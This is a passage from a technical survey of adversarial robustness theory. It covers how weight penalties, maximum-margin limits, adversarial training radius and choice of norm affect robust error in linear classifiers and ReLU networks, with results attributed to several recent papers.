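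An approximate calculation for 8,000 features, using the same kind of Gaussian analysis, shows how large the effect is:

| Penalty | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| λ → 0 | about 7% | about 30% |
| very large λ | about 2% | under 3% |

L-infinity attacks put the l1 norm of the weights inside the loss. When λ is large, the weights are small and the logistic loss is almost linear, so training maximises the average label times score minus ε‖w‖₁. A feature then gets a non-zero weight only if its average product with the label exceeds 0.1 in absolute value. For an irrelevant feature, this average differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 0.03, and only about a dozen of the 7,999 irrelevant features exceed the threshold. The first feature, with an average of about 0.8, is well above it.

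When λ is small, the points closest to the boundary dominate the loss. Some of them have a first feature near zero, and the classifier can give them a large margin only by putting weight on irrelevant features. This makes the weights denser and l-infinity attacks more effective. Two classifiers with the same standard error can therefore have very different robust errors. Suppose the cosine of the angle between each classifier's weights and the true weights is 0.9, which gives both a standard error of 14%. If one spreads its remaining weight evenly over 10 irrelevant features and the other over 1,000, their robust errors under a consistent attack of size 0.1 are about 20% and 83%, respectively.

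Donhauser and colleagues conjecture this mechanism and support it with simulations, but their theorem does not include it. They also found that flipping some training labels could lower robust error when λ went to zero, because it prevented the classifier from reaching the maximum margin. A well-chosen ridge penalty still did better, so they don't recommend adding label noise.

The benefit depends on the setting. If the true weights were spread evenly over all 8,000 features, each feature's average product with the label would be about 0.009, and the threshold would remove the signal along with the noise. Donhauser and colleagues found almost no benefit from ridge against l2 attacks, as expected from the 41% error at both ends of the penalty path.

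They did prove that regularisation helps against l2 attacks in linear regression, but it helps there for a different reason. With eight times as many features as training points, true weights of length 1 and an attack size of 0.4, their formula gives a robust squared error of 1.09 as λ goes to zero, compared with 1.00 for always predicting zero. At λ = 50 the robust error falls to 0.999, although the standard error rises from 0.875 to 0.969. The direction of the weights barely changes, so the gain comes from making predictions smaller. Shrinking the weights wouldn't help a classifier, because its predictions don't depend on their length.

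### Error rates for the largest l1 margin

Because of the l2 penalty, the λ → 0 classifier in those classification experiments isn't the one with the largest l-infinity radius, the maximum-l1-margin classifier. Stojanovic, Donhauser and Yang (2022), in *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers*, worked out its standard error for Gaussian inputs and sparse true weights w\*, scaled to l2 length 1. Without label noise, the error is of order

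(‖w\*‖₁² / n)^(1/3)

up to logarithmic factors. This is also a lower limit on the order of the robust error, which is never smaller than the standard error.

Surprisingly, sparsity doesn't improve this rate beyond its effect on ‖w\*‖₁. Other l1-based classifiers, which don't maximise the smallest margin, reach an error of order s log(d)/√n when only s of the true weights are non-zero, and some specialised methods reach s log(d)/n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as much data for the maximum-margin classifier, 100 times as much for the other l1-based classifiers and 10 times as much for the specialised methods.

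This again happens because the maximum-margin classifier overfits the points closest to the true boundary. With 1,000 points and one relevant feature, the true classifier's margin is about 0.001. The largest l1 margin is at least of order 1/(n‖w\*‖₁)^(1/3), or around 0.1 if we ignore the constant.

Random label noise slows the improvement much further. If a constant fraction of labels is wrong and the classifier still fits every label, its error shrinks like 1/√log(d/n). Halving the error requires raising d/n to its fourth power, such as from 10 to 10,000. Classifiers that maximise the average margin under an l1 constraint, without fitting every label, do much better.

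A very small positive λ doesn't avoid the problem. Stojanovic and colleagues show that their bounds also hold for every classifier that fits the training labels with an l1 margin close to the largest possible. The proofs assume Gaussian inputs, and the lower bound without label noise also assumes sparse true weights.

### A larger training radius can raise robust error

Adversarial training with a larger attack size can also make a classifier less robust on new data. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) proves this for attacks aimed at the feature that determines the label.

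Suppose there are 50 training points with 1,000 features each. The first feature is 6 for the label +1 and −6 for the label −1, and the rest are standard normal noise. An attacker can change the first feature by up to ε < 6, so the correct label never changes. Adversarial training with attack size t effectively reduces the size of the first feature from 6 to 6 − t. In the maximum-l2-margin solution, the weight on this feature is proportional to 6 − t, while the combined length of the noise weights stays at about 4.5 on the same scale. Training against a stronger attack therefore makes the classifier rely less on the only useful feature.

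For a test attack of size 4.5, the resulting robust errors are approximately:

| Attack size in training | Robust error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1.5 | 7% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 4.5 | 31% |

By the theorem, the robust error strictly increases with the training radius whenever d − 1 is larger than n. The theorem also covers small l1 attacks, because the worst l1 perturbation changes only the feature with the largest weight. For these attacks, a larger training radius never lowers the robust radius on the training set, so robustness can improve on the training points while it worsens on new data.

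This result holds only when data are scarce and the attack targets the signal. In the l-infinity example, where the attack mostly affected irrelevant features, adversarial training made the sparse solution possible. Clarysse and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training can also do harm when it maximises the l1 margin, but prove this only for l2.

### Which norm to penalise

Theoretical bounds on robust error give a reason to penalise the dual of the attack norm. With high probability, every classifier whose weights have penalty norm at most W has robust error no greater than the sum of its robust loss on the training set, a multiple of the Rademacher complexity, and a term of order 1/√n. Rademacher complexity measures how well weights of the allowed size can match random labels on the training inputs.

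Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, bound this complexity by the sum of two parts:

standard part + (ε / 2√n) × largest ‖w‖\* among the allowed weights

where ‖·‖\* is the dual of the attack norm. The second part comes from the drop in label times score, which is ε‖w‖\* at every point. Random labels give these equal drops random signs, so they mostly cancel, leaving an average of order ε‖w‖\*/√n.

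If the penalty uses the dual norm, the largest ‖w‖\* is W. With an l2 penalty and l-infinity attacks, it can be √d times W, which is 100W for 10,000 features. But W depends on the penalty's norm, because it has to be large enough to allow a good classifier.

In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) therefore compare l1 and l2 for different kinds of true classifier. They assume the true classifier withstands the attack. In the table, "sparse" means k non-zero entries out of d, all non-zero entries are of order 1, and the attack norm is l-infinity. The bounds omit constants and a common factor of 1/√n.

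| True weights | Inputs | Bound with l1 | Bound with l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | d√log d + εd | d + εd |
| sparse | dense | k√log d + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| dense | sparse | d√log d + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| sparse | sparse | k√log d + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

With k = 100 and d = 10,000, the last row gives about 303 + 100ε for l1 and 100 + 1,000ε for l2, so l1 has the smaller bound once ε exceeds about 0.23. When the true weights are dense and the inputs sparse, l2 has the smaller bound at every ε, even though l1 is the dual of the attack norm.

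A smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error, so Tsilivis and colleagues also ran simulations. They used adversarial training without an explicit penalty, with coordinate descent in place of l1 regularisation and gradient descent in place of l2. When the true weights were sparse and the inputs dense, coordinate descent did better than gradient descent even without attacks, and the difference grew under attack.

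The two methods performed similarly without attacks when both weights and inputs were dense. Under attack, coordinate descent's robust error was more than 20 percentage points lower when data were scarce, a much larger advantage than the bounds had suggested. Coordinate descent had no advantage, even under attack, when the weights were dense and the inputs very sparse. The two methods also converge to the same classifier as the training attack approaches the largest size that a linear classifier can withstand on the training set.

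Vilucchio and colleagues studied explicit penalties more precisely, using Gaussian inputs and a fixed ratio of training points to features. As both numbers grow, the robust error depends on only three properties of the trained weights: their overlap with the true weights, their l2 norm and their dual norm. One can calculate these by solving a small system of equations, without training a classifier. Simulations with 1,000 features and ten random seeds agreed with the formulas.

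An l1 penalty beat an l2 penalty against l-infinity attacks when data were scarce and attacks were large. With as many training points as features, the best order p of the penalty moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack size ε grew, so a p between 1 and 2 did best against medium-sized attacks. The experiments combined these penalties with adversarial training and tuned λ for each one, so they don't show that an l1 penalty alone, or one with λ close to zero, would do as well.

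Part of the l1 advantage with scarce data comes from how the experiments measured robustness. As the number of points per feature goes to zero, the extra error caused by attacks disappears only with the l1 penalty, but every classifier's standard error approaches 50%. The robust error also counts attacks that cross the true boundary, so a nearly useless classifier can score better than the true one. For example, if the true weights are equal on 10,000 standard normal features, an l-infinity attack of size 0.01 gives the true classifier a robust error of 68%, compared with about 50% for a classifier that uses only one feature.

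Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, separate the two kinds of attack. They prove that a consistent attack of size ε can change the prediction at x exactly when

ε × min over μ of ‖w − μw\*‖\* ≥ |w·x|

The minimum is the dual-norm distance from the trained weights w to the nearest multiple of the true weights w\*. It is zero for the true classifier, even if its weights are dense. A classifier can therefore resist consistent attacks either by aligning with the true weights or by having a small dual norm, which is an upper bound on this distance. A dual-norm penalty reduces the norm but can worsen the alignment, for example when an l1 penalty removes features that the true classifier uses.

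The dual norm is therefore the best choice when attacks are large, data are scarce and the true weights are small in that norm, as sparse weights are in l1. When attacks are small, or when the true weights are dense and the inputs are sparse, the structure of the true classifier matters more, and an l2 penalty can be better even against l-infinity attacks.

In practice the true weights are unknown, so the usual way to choose the norm and λ is to compare robust errors on held-out data. This takes little compute for a linear classifier, but it requires choosing ε in advance, which a vanishing penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

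## Neural networks: a margin in weights is not a distance in inputs

Wei and colleagues extend the limit theorem to a large class of neural networks, so a vanishing weight penalty still leads to the largest margin. For these networks, however, the margin no longer equals the robust radius. On some datasets, the networks with the largest margins are much less robust than others that fit the data equally well.

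### The limit theorem for homogeneous networks

In a ReLU network, each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the larger of that sum and zero. If the network has L layers of weights, multiplying every weight by c > 0 multiplies the score by c^L, one factor of c per layer. The score is therefore positively homogeneous of degree L in the weights. A linear classifier is the case L = 1.

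Write θ for all the weights together and f(x; θ) for the score. Wei and colleagues minimise

average logistic loss + λ‖θ‖ʳ

for any norm and any power r above 0. They assume that f is continuous and positively homogeneous in θ, with some degree a, and that some θ labels every training point correctly. As λ → 0, the margin of the global minimiser,

minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) / ‖θ‖ᵃ

then tends to the largest possible value.

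The linear proof carries over because it only compares classifiers of equal norm. For a network with norm R and margin γ, the smallest product of label and score is Rᵃγ, so Rᵃ replaces R in the proof. For the average exponential loss, the same steps bound the gap in the margin by (log n)/Rᵃ. Convergence is as slow as in the linear case because Rᵃ again grows only like log(1/λ)/γ.

The theorem needs three things:

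- **Separability.** Large networks usually satisfy this, since they can fit almost any labels.
- **Homogeneity.** With one hidden layer, biases inside the hidden neurons do no harm, because v·max(0, w·x + b) changes by c² when v, w and b all change by c. A bias added to the output changes only by c, which breaks the condition. So do skip connections that add a layer's unchanged input to its output.
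- **A global minimum.** The penalised problem is non-convex, so training may stop elsewhere. Wei and colleagues prove that gradient descent with added noise comes close to the global minimum in a polynomial number of steps, but only for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and a smoother activation than ReLU.

Wei and colleagues prove an upper bound on test error that shrinks as the margin in the weights grows. They also trained a network with one hidden layer on 200 synthetic points with 20 features, 20 times with a penalty (λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴) and 20 times without. The penalty improved both the margin and the test accuracy.

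### What training reaches

Without a penalty, the known results guarantee less than a global optimum. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, restate a theorem that Lyu and Li proved in 2019 and Ji and Telgarsky completed in 2020. It concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on a homogeneous ReLU network with the exponential or logistic loss. Once the total loss falls below a fixed threshold, the weights converge in direction to a stationary point of the problem

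minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i

Here "stationary" means that the weights satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order conditions for an optimum.

Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, prove similar results for newer optimisers. Adam reaches a stationary point of the margin problem for the l-infinity norm, and Muon reaches one for the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. The proofs assume that the learning rate decays, that the weights converge in direction with a positive margin, and that the score is differentiable in the weights, which excludes ReLU but allows its square. The proof for Adam also omits the small constant in the denominator of its update.

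In Gronich and Vardi's experiments, networks with one hidden layer classified 2,048 handwritten digits as even or odd. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest l2 margin, Muon the largest spectral margin, and Adam and sign descent with momentum the largest l-infinity margins. The pattern also appeared with ordinary ReLU. Gronich and Vardi leave open how this affects the robustness of networks.

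A criterion in their proof also applies to explicit penalties. Every limiting direction of the weights is a stationary point of the margin problem if the loss goes to zero, the margin stays positive, and the weights line up with the negative gradient of the loss. The third condition holds exactly at a stationary point of the penalised problem, because the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel there. So even if training with a tiny penalty misses the global minimum, it still approaches a stationary point of the margin problem, provided the other two conditions hold.

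### Distance depends on the input gradient

The margin is the score divided by a power of the weight norm. The distance to the boundary depends on how fast the score changes as the input moves. For a linear classifier, this rate is the dual norm of w at every input, so the margin and the distance agree.

Faghri and colleagues derive the corresponding formula for networks that are linear in the input near each training point. For a small enough perturbation δ,

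f(xᵢ + δ) = f(xᵢ) + δ·∇f(xᵢ)

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the input. The linear argument then applies at each point separately, and the robust radius is

minᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖\*

as long as this value lies within the region where the network is linear. Unlike w, the gradient can differ from one training point to the next.

Outside that region the formula can fail badly. Take one feature, with x = 1 labelled +1 and x = −1 labelled −1, and the network

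f(x) = −1 + 100 max(0, x − 0.9) − 100 max(0, x − 0.92)

The score is −1 up to x = 0.9, rises to 1 at x = 0.92 and stays there. The gradient is zero at both training points, so the formula gives an infinite radius. But the boundary is at 0.91, only 0.09 from the positive point, while a boundary at 0 would give a radius of 1. A gradient-based attack would also fail at x = 1, so the network would look robust. This is gradient masking, and Faghri and colleagues warn that strong gradient penalties can cause it.

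A reliable bound uses the Lipschitz constant, the steepest rate at which the score changes anywhere. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, use the fact that an input's distance to the boundary is at least its absolute score divided by this constant. The weights limit the Lipschitz constant, so a margin in the weights does guarantee some robustness. In a ReLU network with L layers, the l2 Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is at most (‖θ‖₂²/L)^(L/2). Hence

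l2 robust radius ≥ L^(L/2) × l2 margin

For a network with one hidden layer, the radius is at least twice the margin. Maximising the margin therefore maximises a lower bound on the radius, not the radius itself.

### A larger margin with a smaller radius

Vardi and colleagues give an example where the two goals conflict. With 100 features, it has 100 training points, each with a different feature equal to 10 and the rest equal to zero. The first 50 points have the label +1 and the others −1. Consider three networks:

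- **A** has one neuron per point, max(0, xⱼ/5 − 1), added for the first 50 features and subtracted for the rest.
- **B** has one neuron per point without a bias, max(0, xⱼ/10), with the same signs.
- **C** has one neuron per class. It subtracts max(0, (x₅₁ + … + x₁₀₀)/10) from max(0, (x₁ + … + x₅₀)/10).

Vardi and colleagues compare A and B, and C makes the conflict sharper. For all three, the label times the score is exactly 1 at every training point. To compare their margins fairly, we can rescale each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights to have equal length. This leaves the score unchanged and makes the total norm as small as possible.

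| Network | l2 margin | Radius guaranteed by the margin | Actual l2 radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.01 | **5.0** |
| B | 0.050 | 0.10 | 1.4 |
| C | **0.354** | 0.71 | 1.0 |

The ranking by margin is the reverse of the ranking by radius. In network A, the biases keep each neuron off until its feature passes 5, so small changes to the other features have no effect. An attacker has to lower the one large feature from 10 to 5. These biases add to the weight norm, so a penalty on that norm discourages them.

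Without them, an attacker can raise all 50 features of the opposite class slightly. In network B, raising each by 0.2 and lowering the large feature by the same amount is enough. Network C is no more robust than the best linear classifier, whose radius is also 1.0.

Network B also shows that the gradient formula can give the wrong radius at a ReLU kink. At each training point, 99 of the neurons are exactly at the threshold where they switch on. Software usually sets the derivative there to zero, which gives an input gradient of length 0.1 and a predicted radius of 10, but the true radius is 1.4.

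### Every stationary point can be non-robust

Vardi and colleagues prove that this conflict is general for one kind of data. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer and n training inputs of length √d, where d is the number of features. Let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. The theorem requires

n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

so the inputs must be nearly orthogonal and not too numerous. Each class must also make up at least a fixed share of the data.

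Under these conditions, every stationary point of the l2 margin problem is vulnerable to a perturbation whose l2 norm is of order √(d/n). The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for the other class, flips the prediction at every training point. It lies along Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so an attacker can compute its direction from the training data alone. Yet a network with one neuron per training point, built like network A, has a radius of order √d. For nearly orthogonal data with n proportional to d, the vulnerable networks therefore have a bounded radius while the best possible radius grows like √d.

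The proof uses the fact that, at a stationary point, each neuron's incoming weights are a combination of training inputs. Inputs from the class the neuron supports have non-negative coefficients, and the others have non-positive ones. Because the inputs are nearly orthogonal, moving a positive example in the direction −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ lowers the weighted sum in every neuron that supports the label +1 and raises it in every neuron that supports −1.

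Some of the opposing neurons may start switched off, as in network A. But stationarity also ties each bias to the same coefficients, so these neurons can't be far below their thresholds. A short first move brings them all to their thresholds, and a second pushes the score down to −1.

Vardi and colleagues state the result for gradient flow, but it also covers the limit of a vanishing l2 penalty. Scaling up a network's weights relaxes every constraint that holds with equality, so the constraint qualification is met and a network with the largest margin satisfies the KKT conditions. The perturbation pushes the scores past zero to −1 or 1, so it still works on networks close enough to the limit. For these data, a sufficiently small penalty therefore produces a non-robust network even if training finds the global minimum.

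The theorem covers only small datasets, or larger ones in which few points attain the margin exactly, but experiments suggest that the effect extends further. Vardi and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden neurons on between d^0.5 and d^1.5 random inputs, where d is the number of features and ranged from 100 to 1,000. A single perturbation much smaller than √d flipped the classification of every point whose label times score was within 10% of the smallest, and these points made up at least 92% of the data. With d training points, changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

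### Clustered data and a different activation

Random labels on nearly orthogonal inputs leave little to learn, so the next question was whether networks that generalise well have the same weakness. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that, for clustered data and with high probability, every stationary point of the margin problem generalises well but is non-robust, although robust networks exist.

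*Feature Averaging* (2024) measures the loss of robustness for data in k clusters whose centres are about √d apart. A network with one neuron per cluster, and a bias that filters out the other clusters, has a robust radius of order √d. Gradient descent converges to a network whose robust radius is smaller by a factor of order √k, which is about ten for 100 clusters if we ignore constants.

The architecture can change this outcome. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) finds that, for the same kind of problem, replacing ReLU with a polynomial version biases gradient flow towards robust networks instead. The weight norm alone therefore doesn't determine how robust the network is.

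### The exact case: linear convolutional networks

Two-layer linear convolutional networks are an exception, because their score is linear in the input. They behave like diagonal networks after a Fourier transform. If training finds the global minimum, a vanishing l2 penalty on the weights of both layers therefore leads to the largest robust radius against perturbations measured by their largest Fourier coefficient. Gradient descent without a penalty can approach the same classifier, but in experiments by Faghri and colleagues it did so slowly.

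Such a classifier also resists attacks on a few pixels. In an image with d pixel values, changing one value by s changes each Fourier coefficient by only s/√d. For an image with 3,072 values, a classifier with a Fourier radius of R therefore withstands any perturbation with an l1 norm below about 55R.

The guarantee doesn't extend to deep non-linear networks. Faghri and colleagues attacked leading CIFAR-10 defences, including adversarially trained ones, with perturbations bounded in this Fourier norm. Perturbations of size 20/255, which are still hard to see, reduced the accuracy of all the networks to almost zero.

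### Penalties on outputs, gradients and Lipschitz constants

For linear classifiers, robustness to the matching attack is greatest as the penalty approaches zero. Faghri and colleagues used TRADES, a method that penalises changes in a network's predictions under attack, to look for the same pattern in a deep network. They trained WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using the best attack size for training, and tested it with 40-step attacks. Robustness fell as the penalty coefficient shrank, the opposite of the linear result.

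TRADES penalises predictions rather than weights, so this doesn't test the limit theorem directly. A small coefficient may also have had too little effect within 200 epochs, as with the tiny penalties on linear models. Faghri and colleagues suggest that smaller coefficients could help with a large enough network and longer training, but don't demonstrate it.

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained with weight decay and a variant of adversarial training closely related to TRADES. The theorem describes the limit in which the amount of data and the width grow while the attack size ε and the weight-decay coefficient λ go to zero, with λ/ε tending to a positive number α. For example, with n training points, λ and ε can both equal n^(−1/3), which is 0.01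 when n is one million.

Along a subsequence, the trained networks approach a function with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such functions, the limit minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖\* + α × complexity of f

The complexity is the smallest weight-decay penalty needed to represent f with an infinitely wide network. For a linear score and l-infinity attacks, the sum is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. The attack penalty thus adds the dual norm of the input gradient, which a weight penalty leaves out. But it controls only the average gradient, so it doesn't guarantee the largest robust radius.

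Lunk and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and a fixed weight-decay coefficient. Adversarial training with small l-infinity attacks lowered the average l1 norm of the input gradient while keeping accuracy close to that of ordinary training. It also made the gradients sparser, whereas weight decay alone did not.

Another approach penalises an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it does not rely only on gradients at the training points. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard. In *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) start from a trained network with one hidden layer. They keep its outgoing weights fixed and record which neurons are active at each training point, then solve a convex problem to improve the incoming weights. Repeating this step never increases the training objective.

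They tested networks with 100 hidden neurons on regression tasks, with ten trials and attacks of size 0, 0.1 and 0.2. On four datasets, for at least one choice of starting network, only their method had the lowest median error at all three attack sizes. The experiments don't cover classification, so they don't show how much the penalty would increase a robust radius.

Network size also limits what any such penalty can achieve. Von Berg and colleagues prove that, under assumptions about the data distribution, if a classifier fits noisy labels, the training points must lie close to its decision boundary on average unless it has many parameters. With p parameters, n training points and d features, the average distance is at most of order √(p/(nd)) in high dimensions. A large average distance therefore needs p of order nd, which is about 154 million for 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, ignoring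 constants.

They also trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 to at least 99% training accuracy. In networks with eight hidden layers, the average distance to the decision boundary, the ratio of score to Lipschitz constant, and test accuracy all rose with width. The weight norms did not follow this pattern.
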